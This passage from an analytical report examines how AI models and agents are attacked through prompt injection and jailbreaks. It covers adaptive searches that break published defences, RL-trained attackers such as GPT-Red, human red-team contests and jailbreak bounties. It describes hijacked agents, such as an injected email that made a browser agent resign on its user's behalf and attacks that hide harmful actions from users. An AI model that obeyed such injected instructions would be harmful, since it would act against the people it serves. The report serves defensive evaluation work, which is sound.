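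The first row shows that four out of five of the older attacks that used to work now fail. This matters because criminals often copy old attacks. Google cannot attribute all of the improvement to the new training, since Gemini 2.5 differs from its predecessor in other ways, but users are better protected whatever the cause.

The first two rows come from tests with different prompts and tools, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% does not measure the effect of adaptation. The calendar scenario might be harder to defend. The second row shows that at least one attack still worked nearly every time after the training. The team's own attack program could find this attack, but a developer who ran only the first test would have seen no sign of it.

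The third row is the hardest to interpret. Adding a warning takes no retraining, so a fall from 94.6% to 6.2% would be a large improvement from a few words of text. The trained model may have already learned to recognise injections, with the warning making it more likely to apply that ability. But Shi and colleagues do not say whether they developed the attack again with the warning in place. If they reused the attack from the second row, then 6.2% is a static result, and their own experience with spotlighting suggests that an attacker who practised against the warning would do better. Until someone runs that test, 6.2% is safest to read as the success rate of an attacker who does not know about the warning.

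### Why 94.6% is not a likelihood

The 94.6% applies only to calendar entries that the assistant reads. An entry cannot work if the user deletes it or never asks about it. As in the rest of the study, the attackers faced no rate limits or monitoring.

The test also leaves out the product's other safeguards. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists five of them, including asking the user for confirmation. Many users will say no if the assistant asks whether to send their passport number to a stranger, but confirmation may protect them less well after they have approved fifty harmless requests that week.

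Shi and colleagues report the best attack in each class, so someone who runs the attack program once and sends whatever it produces should expect a lower success rate.

The query counts need similar care. Shi and colleagues report how many queries went into the best attack, not how many the attacker needed before any attack worked. The count can be too high for a criminal who would accept an attack that succeeds one time in five and so stop much earlier. It can also be too low, because it omits the queries spent on worse attacks, and the attacker cannot know in advance which search will produce the best attack. Because the count includes a batch of conversations for each candidate, an attacker who needs success in only one mailbox might manage with far fewer queries.

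### Twelve other defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, count queries to the first successful attack and compare static and adaptive attacks on the same test cases. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, using methods they thought likely to beat each one. The attack success rates previously reported for most of these defences were near zero, but Nasr and colleagues reached rates above 90% for most of the 12.

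The Gemini evaluations used four families of attack. The first calculates improvements to an attack from the model's internal parameters. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks. The third has a language model revise earlier attempts based on the target's responses. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in a contest.

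The defences fall into four groups. The first adds wording to the prompt, the second trains the model on known attacks, the third uses separate detectors to screen the text, and the fourth relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know, such as a hidden test question.

For injections, Nasr and colleagues mainly used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat. They chose 80 scenarios and, in each, tried AgentDojo's standard attack template before letting the revising program search for a better attack with at most 800 queries. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the assistant still completed with the defence in place.

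| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
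| MELON (second, hidden run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Two of the defences reduced the static attack's success rate to zero, but the search still got past them in most scenarios. The difference is even clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The static template never worked on it, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the configuration. The static attack is a weak comparison because it is a single template that developers have long known about, and a large, varied static set would probably have found more. Even so, all eight static results were zero, so a developer could not have used them to tell the 47% configuration from the 81% one.

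The two defences that reword the prompt are relevant to the 6.2% in the Gemini study. Against an attacker who adapted to them, each raised the median from 13 queries to 14, which shows that a change of wording can add little protection once the attacker adapts to it. The result does not prove that Google's warning would fail, because neither defence is the same as that warning and the Gemini 2.5 Pro in this experiment was a finished model that had already had Google's training.

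Researchers can measure the effect of training against known attacks by comparing Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, with the original model. With no other defence, the training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%. The rate for adaptive attacks fell only from 100% to 96%, while the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. In this case at least, training gave much better protection against copied attacks but only slightly increased the effort needed for new ones. Gemini's results look similar. Nasr and colleagues expect better results from generating new attacks during training, as earlier research on image recognition did, but only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

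Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different request and flags a possible attack if the assistant takes the same actions. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an attack search with no information about the defence succeeded in 76% of scenarios, compared with 95% for a search that used the published design. Keeping a defence secret would therefore give a developer some protection, but far less than the defence's static score suggests.

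These results are not a fully independent check on the Gemini study, because six researchers worked on both. But the Google employees among them broke a Google detector that protected a Google model, a result Google had no incentive to produce.

The claim is also limited because Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the assistant fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data. For example, an email assistant could decide to fetch the mail, summarise it and stop, and nothing written in an email could add a step. This design would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. It makes the assistant less useful, since it could not act on an email that asks its owner to move a meeting, but that limitation would be acceptable for some products.

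### What a query count does and doesn't measure

A 100% rate in the table and the 94.6% rate in the Gemini study measure different things. Nasr and colleagues count a scenario as broken if the search finds any text that works there within 800 queries, so each scenario can have its own attack. Shi and colleagues take one text and count how many of 500 unseen conversations it works on. The first measure suits a state group that has studied one official's assistant and can test a message for her in advance, while the second suits a criminal who sends the same message to everyone. A median of 13 queries is therefore no evidence that a universal attack on Gemini would need equally few queries.

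The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on whether successful attacks are counted per submission or per challenge. In the human contest, 0.4% of the submissions against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the contestants submitted many attempts and between them beat every challenge. Whether 0.4% is reassuring depends on how many attempts the product allows and whether anyone is monitoring them.

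The medians also exclude failed attacks. With spotlighting, the search broke 47% of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios, using a median of 73.5 queries on those it broke. It failed on more than half of the scenarios after 800 queries, so the median over all scenarios is above 800, more than ten times the reported median. An attacker deciding whether to start needs the larger number because they don't know whether their target is among the 47%. For undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median covers all scenarios because the search broke every one.

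The count excludes the calls an attacker would pay for to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the search used to write its attacks, and to another model, which graded them. Against the detectors, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which a real product would normally not reveal. Without that score, an attacker might need more queries, though the contestants succeeded with less feedback.

Even with these corrections, the numbers in the table are small. The strongest defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the median from 13 queries to 46, which a patient person could type in an afternoon. It also cut the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed by about half. By comparison, one well-known method that calculates attacks from a model's parameters uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A defence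 that forced attackers to use that many queries would make monitoring and rate limits far more effective, because few customers have an innocent reason to send so many nearly identical requests.

In most cases the search stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would do better than one long one. If so, a limit of a few hundred attempts per account would hardly slow an attacker with ten accounts.

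Nasr and colleagues treat attack cost as secondary. They give their attackers ample computing power and, like cryptographers, ask only whether a defence breaks. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. Google DeepMind says it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". The two standards suit different adversaries. A defence that takes a day of computing to break would not protect an official whose mail a state group wants to read, but it may stop people willing to spend only ten minutes on an attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such unsophisticated attackers. Testing whether Google is achieving its aim would require comparing the cost of reaching the same success rate on each new version of Gemini, with the same attack program and the same access.

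### Tests of later Gemini models

Outside researchers have since tested newer versions of Gemini, though none repeated Google's email test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is the closest parallel to the comparison of static and adaptive attacks. It compared single adversarial prompts with conversations in which the attacker keeps going after a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single prompts succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 18.1% of the time and conversations 73.3% of the time.

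These attackers talk to the model directly, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an injected email would work. The conversational figure also has a margin of error of around nine percentage points either way, assuming Conley and Chang divided their 1,456 conversations evenly among the 15 models, or about 97 each. A fourfold difference is still far too large to be due to sampling error.

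Persistence did not help against every model. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, 64.9% of the single prompts succeeded, but only 30.9% of the conversations did. An attack that responds to the target is therefore not always stronger than a fixed one, so a developer has to run both.

Another result for Gemini 3 Pro casts doubt on the query count as a measure of attack cost. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) presents a system for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In its experiments, attacks developed on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 transferred more strongly to Gemini 3 Pro than to other GPT models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model and use it against another company's model without querying the second model first. A limit on queries to Gemini would not raise the cost of developing such an attack.

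The security company PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of injection attacks on office tasks, is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If this is correct, the pattern continues in the Gemini 4 generation, since other benchmarks recorded a success rate of zero for a model that a new set of attacks could break. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this result, and its claim would be true even if only one attack had succeeded.

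Google designs its current products on the assumption that some injections will get past the model. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* states that no detector catches every attempt, so the company adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. More persuasive wording does not weaken these rules, although an attacker may find an address that they allow.

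## Experiments with trained automated attackers

The Gemini attack programs start a new search for each attack. Developers can also train a language model to attack, so that it applies what it learned from one target to the next. OpenAI trained one such model, GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026 and credits with making GPT-5.6 Sol the company's most resistant model to prompt injection. Four months later, a university study found that an agent retrained on more successful attacks can be easier to hijack than one retrained on fewer.

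### How an attacker and a defender train together

Joint training uses reinforcement learning on both sides. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study with the same lead author as the report on 100 products, apply it to jailbreaks. The attacking model writes several attacks for one harmful goal, the defending model answers each of them, and a third model scores how well each answer serves the goal. In the simplest version, the training signal for attack *i* is

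$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attack's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update then makes attacks like the four successes more likely.

After ten such steps, the program freezes the attacker and trains the defender. The defender earns a reward when its answers to harmful requests do not serve the attacker's goal, and when its answers to harmless requests are helpful. Without the reward for helpfulness, it could get a perfect score by refusing everything. An email assistant that encounters an injection still has to do the user's task, so researchers often reward it only if it finishes that task without carrying out the injected one.

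Once the defender resists an attack, it earns less than the group average, and training makes the attacker produce it less often. The attacker must then find attacks that still work to keep its reward. But if all 16 attacks in a group fail, their rewards all equal the average and the attacker gets no training signal. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

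A stronger attacker also produced a safer defender. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original defender 18.8% of the time. Training against a small attacker reduced this rate to 8.1%, and training against one twice the size reduced it to 4.7%. However, the defender trained against the larger attacker answered only 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.2% before training.

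Rerunning a fixed attack suite shows whether old attacks still work. An attacker trained jointly with the defender changes its attacks after each update, so it can find weaknesses that a repair has left or created. Because the attacker changes, its success rate is a poor measure of the defender's progress. If the rate falls from 20% to 10%, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have become worse. To compare versions of the defender, a developer still needs a fixed suite or a frozen copy of the attacker.

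### The Atlas browser

OpenAI used a trained attacker on Atlas, its web browser, which includes an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary.

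One resulting attack was an email with instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to her chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned for her. OpenAI retrained the agent against newly found attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

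According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The resignation email is good evidence that the method finds serious attacks. But the company gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so its account does not show how much safer the browser became.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) extends the method from one browser agent to many settings. The company trained its attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied collection of defending models. Each scenario has its own threat model, which specifies what GPT-Red controls (such as an email body, part of a file or a web page banner) and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

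Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red because it would be as useful to criminals as to red teams.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on an internal copy of a public injection contest. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which had appeared in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not report how long either side worked or how many attempts it made, so the result does not show which side found attacks with less effort. OpenAI also does not say whether the humans succeeded in any of the 16% of scenarios where GPT-Red failed. If they did, human testers would still add coverage.

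The company's figures for the defence come from several different tests.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | Rate not given | One-sixth as many failures |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in settings held out from training | Falling with each release, no figures in the text | 0.05% succeed |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought", one class of direct injection | Over 95% succeed on GPT-5.1 | Under 10% succeed |
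| Several indirect-injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing | Rate not given | Over 97% accuracy |

The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model in the first row as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. A direct injection is usually one that the attacker enters into the model's input, but the email assistant's problem is indirect injection, for which OpenAI reports only the result in the last row. If accuracy were just above 97%, the failure rate would be nearly 3%, about 60 times the 0.05% for direct injections. The true rate may be much lower, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

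The 0.05% success rate was also measured using GPT-Red, the attacker whose injections helped to train GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the test settings were new, the model had already trained against GPT-Red's style of attack. An attacker with a different style might succeed more often. OpenAI also doesn't report training GPT-Red further against the finished model to see whether its success rate would recover.

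OpenAI says, again without giving figures, that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests. All of these gains are self-reported, and the announcement includes no outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test that came closest to an outside check targeted a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that the company Andon Labs built. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated agent whose tool calls it could see. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested.

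This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real product that someone else built. But OpenAI both ran and reported the test, which measures how strong the attacker is rather than how well GPT-5.6 Sol is protected. A criminal who practiced on a copy would leave no record with the live agent's operator, but would first have to build a faithful copy.

### More attacks, weaker defence

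*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacking tool that finds more successful attacks also provides better training material. It compared two published tools, RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Both use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections.

Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo using three attacks not used in the training. One was static, and the other two revised their injections over about 250 attempts per task.

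The worst-case hijack rate (the highest of the three success rates) was 47.5% after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The team repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy the actions it would take without an injection. It also tested its own attacking tool, part of the PIPETTE system. The table gives the worst-case rates, with the number of training attacks in brackets.

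| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

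PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings, but on Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only one task out of 40 in one setting and two in the other. The only large gap is in the first row, where 19 tasks were hijacked under the defence based on PISmith's collection and 11 under the one based on RL-Hammer's. Even there, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 33% to 62% and 16% to 43%.

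The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend. The team picked them because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the retrained models, but they overstate how often an attack would work on an ordinary task.

An agent can also have a low hijack rate because it does less. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. The full PIPETTE system avoids this drop by checking each planned action against the user's request and by training on individual words as well as the final result. The persistent attacks still succeeded in up to 10% of tasks on the three models that the team tested against them.

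### Testing the explanation

He and colleagues think that many of PISmith's successes repeat a few techniques. For example, an injection may claim that the user's task is already complete and then give the agent a new one. Once this works, the attacking model can keep earning rewards by rewording the claim for each new task. Thousands of such attacks may teach the agent to ignore that claim and little else. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have measures to encourage variety, but these measures act on the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer's model, for instance, could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

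To test this, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, without its names and account numbers. It grouped the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques, then measured how well the dictionary explained a set of attacks that neither tool had produced. If a tool kept finding relevant techniques, this score should rise as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds. PIPETTE's attacking model earns an extra reward of

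$$r_{\text{coverage}} = s\,(1 - E),$$

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *E* is how fully the dictionary already explains it. An exact repeat earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60.

This supports the claim that both tools repeat themselves. But if both do, repetition alone does not explain why training on one collection produced a better defender than training on the other. The tools also differ in how they sample attacks, and nobody has checked whether the model that grades the explanations agrees with human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that low coverage is the only cause.

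OpenAI had already written that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed ways to reward variety. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigated where the repetition starts. He trained one attacker to write jailbreaks against a defender that also learned and another against a frozen defender, rewarding both only for success. To measure variety, he represented the meaning of each attack numerically, averaged the distances between attacks with the same goal, and compared the result with that of the untrained attacker.

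After 12 updates, the attacker facing the frozen defender had kept 49.6% of its variety, while the attacker facing the learning defender had kept 89.1%. After 24 updates, the figures were 51.9% and 55.2%, so the learning defender had delayed the loss of variety but not prevented it. By then, more than four in five attacks in both experiments began with the same four words.

The reward probably caused this narrowing. In three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at each of 72 updates, so training on success favoured a narrower set from the start. A check for copied phrases would not have detected this, because the overlap in wording between attacks barely changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same difficulty in their joint training, where two methods for keeping word choice varied did little to broaden the attacker's strategies.

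OpenAI says that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but it publishes no measure of how diverse GPT-Red's attacks are. Tava's result is a reason to want that evidence. It does not refute OpenAI's claim, because GPT-Red trained against a collection of defenders with far more computing power, while Tava's defender received only about 12 small training steps at a time. Tava also ran each version only once, and two of his runs already differed noticeably after two attacker updates, when their settings were still identical.

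These studies make it likely that attackers trained only for success end up repeating similar attacks. The evidence that this repetition weakens the defender is much weaker. It consists mainly of PIPETTE's 40 tasks and a suggestion by Bullwinkel and colleagues that a narrow range of attacks may explain why their defender did poorly on one unfamiliar family of jailbreaks. None of these studies tested the effect directly by training defenders on equally large sets of attacks that differ only in how many techniques they include.

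### What a count of successful attacks shows

With reinforcement learning, the largest of the three attack collections gave Qwen3-4B its best defence and the second largest gave it its worst, so the number of attacks does not determine how good the defence is. Nor does it show how many tasks are vulnerable, because many attacks can succeed on the same task. PISmith's 7,132 successes came from 385 tasks (about 19 per task), and RL-Hammer's 4,282 came from 187 tasks (about 23 per task).

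A developer could learn more by sorting successes by technique and recording when each one first appeared. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, then gives the chance that the next success will use a new technique:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of successes and $f_1$ is the number of techniques seen exactly once. If 7 techniques appeared once among 7,000 successes, the chance would be about one in a thousand. The estimate assumes that the successes are independent draws from an attacker that isn't changing, so a developer should apply it to a frozen attacker after training.

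Even then, it covers only what this attacker is likely to find. A tool that keeps repeating one trick will produce a very low value, even though a person might find a new technique within an hour. Sorting by harm has a similar weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the number of threat categories in which an attack succeeds. One technique could succeed in all six of its categories, so it adds a separate requirement for diversity. *AutoPI* (2026) also argues that evaluations must account for coverage. The most useful evidence would come from attacks by people or tools that had no part in the training.

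### Why the compute bill is not the criminal's price

OpenAI has not published what GPT-Red cost. Suppose that its training cost $10 million and that it then found a million working attacks. The average would be $10 per attack, but someone who wanted only one attack would still have to pay for the training first. A criminal may need only one that works, whereas OpenAI wanted a large and varied supply to train its models on.

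The total bill can therefore greatly overstate the criminal's cost. In the PIPETTE study, a search program hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 2025 open model, in 92.5% of the 40 tasks. The program needed at most 248 attempts per task, and the model that wrote its attacks was small enough to run on a good laptop. Criminals can also reuse a published attacker, even on new targets. The best attacker from Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful goals against three models that were not used in its training.

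The average can also understate the cost, because a developer's attacker has help that outsiders lack. OpenAI gave the Atlas attacker the agent's private reasoning, which the company regards as an advantage over outside adversaries. OpenAI also doesn't risk closed accounts or arrest, and it already employs people who can train an attacking model. Outsiders could instead download a model without safety training, but in the Microsoft experiments such models succeeded on only 11% to 55% of harmful goals against GPT-4.1, compared with about 90% for the best trained attacker.

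OpenAI came closest to measuring an attacker's effort in a test on Codex, its programming agent. Across ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used fewer tokens than an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to attack. The test compared the two attackers' running costs but left out the cost of training GPT-Red. To estimate what a criminal would pay, a developer could give the attacker only an outsider's view of the product, enforce the normal account limits, and record the queries, tokens and closed accounts up to the first success. The developer would have to report the cost of building the attacker separately, because the state group in the earlier threat model might pay it, while most criminals would wait for a free copy.

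## Human attackers in competitions and bug bounties

A person can attack a model without paying for a large training run, but needs time and may give up before succeeding. Competitions and bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, can show how long people persist, what skills they need and what reward attracts them. They also reach people a developer would probably never hire. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a lawyer from Melbourne was the top performer on the original Arena, a contest website that the US security company Gray Swan launched in 2024.

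### The 2025 agent contest

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a month-long contest in which people attacked AI agents. In one of its 44 simulated settings, the agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients and a rule against showing a patient's record to other users. The contestant had to obtain someone else's record.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, on Gray Swan's own site, gives the same totals. Every model failed repeatedly in every setting, so the contest could rank them only by how often they failed. Anthropic's Claude models failed least often.

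Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, which is much higher because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. By this measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The 27.1% figure is more relevant to an outsider who emails the assistant. The gap doesn't prove that indirect injection is five times as easy, since contestants chose where to spend their effort and the two kinds of attack did not cover all the same settings.

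Many attacks also worked on models the contestant had not targeted. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of the organisers, puts the share at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the settings with one attack per setting, and most did so in nearly all settings with ten. Someone who obtained this collection could attack a new model without knowing how to write an attack, which is one reason the team planned to keep it private.

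### Injections that the user does not notice

The next contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, was harder. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and then give its user an answer that showed no sign of it. For example, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and a planted email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This attack would not have counted as a success in Google's email test.

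*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models over three weeks in late 2025, of which 8,648 succeeded. The table compares the most and least vulnerable of the 13 models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
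| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks collected from all 13 models | 45% | 2.5% |

Gemini failed 17 times as often per attempt, but in only about three times as many scenarios. The criminal cares more about the failure rate per attempt, while the state group with a single target cares more about the number of scenarios in which the model fails.

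Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 were especially likely to work on other models. The 44 in the collection succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The few people who could beat Opus may also write better attacks in general. In either case, a developer can learn more from attacks that beat the strongest competing model than from a larger number that beat a weak one.

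The contest probably overstates what an outsider could achieve. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked model providers to switch off their additional filters. Some successes were partly luck, because many successful attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same models.

OpenAI copied this contest to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

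### The relaunched Arena

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the IPI Arena up to August 2026. On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched its website with a larger contest called IPI Black. Kahn reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The targets are closer to real products than before. They include the software that gives a released model its tools, and Gray Swan says every model on the public site has its guardrails on.

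The prize pool is more than seven times the $40,000 of the first IPI Arena. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that setting up an attack now takes more technical expertise and that fewer people are both able and willing to try. Sponsors may therefore be offering more because attackers are scarce as well as because the targets are difficult, so the increase doesn't show that agents have become seven times harder to attack.

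The nearest published figures since then come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. According to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report, injections on the tracker compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 2.5%, so PromptArmor's claim to have the only benchmark with a successful attack on that model no longer holds. Because these rates come from benchmarks rather than contests, they don't measure how long contestants worked or how many attempts they needed.

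### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen requests to its Claude models and the models' answers. The company trained the classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of what Claude should and should not help with. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

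In the first bounty, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants received ten forbidden questions and had to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of them in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that the reward was $15,000 and that nobody succeeded.

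By the earlier calculation for repeated test runs, 3,000 hours without a success is still consistent with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. But that calculation treats all hours as equal, and a person's hundredth hour may be far more productive than a beginner's first, because they have learned which approaches fail. The participants averaged about 16 hours each.

The second round was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a single jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with Claude. Four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak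 and two used separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than the two advertised rewards.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first round tested a prototype and the crowd and the task were also different. They do show that an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. A developer who had stopped after the first round would have had no universal jailbreak to learn from, despite 3,000 hours of work.

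Anthropic has continued to pay for such attacks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against then-unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As an invitation to take part, it does not report payouts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a standing programme that covers deployed systems and tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. Unlike a one-week challenge, a standing programme can show whether a later version has become easier to break, provided that skilled people keep trying.

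### One defence, three measures

The February challenge shows how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the unit of measurement. The table compares the challenge with Claude Opus 4.5 in the IPI Arena, where contestants faced no classifiers.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5, IPI Arena | Claude with classifiers, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | about 200 | over 75,000 |
| Calendar time to first success | at most three weeks | at most eight days |
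| Prize money per success | about $5 (average for all 13 models) | $13,750 |

The classifiers look about 375 times as strong as Opus when measured by attempts, nearly 3,000 times as strong by prize money, and no stronger by calendar time.

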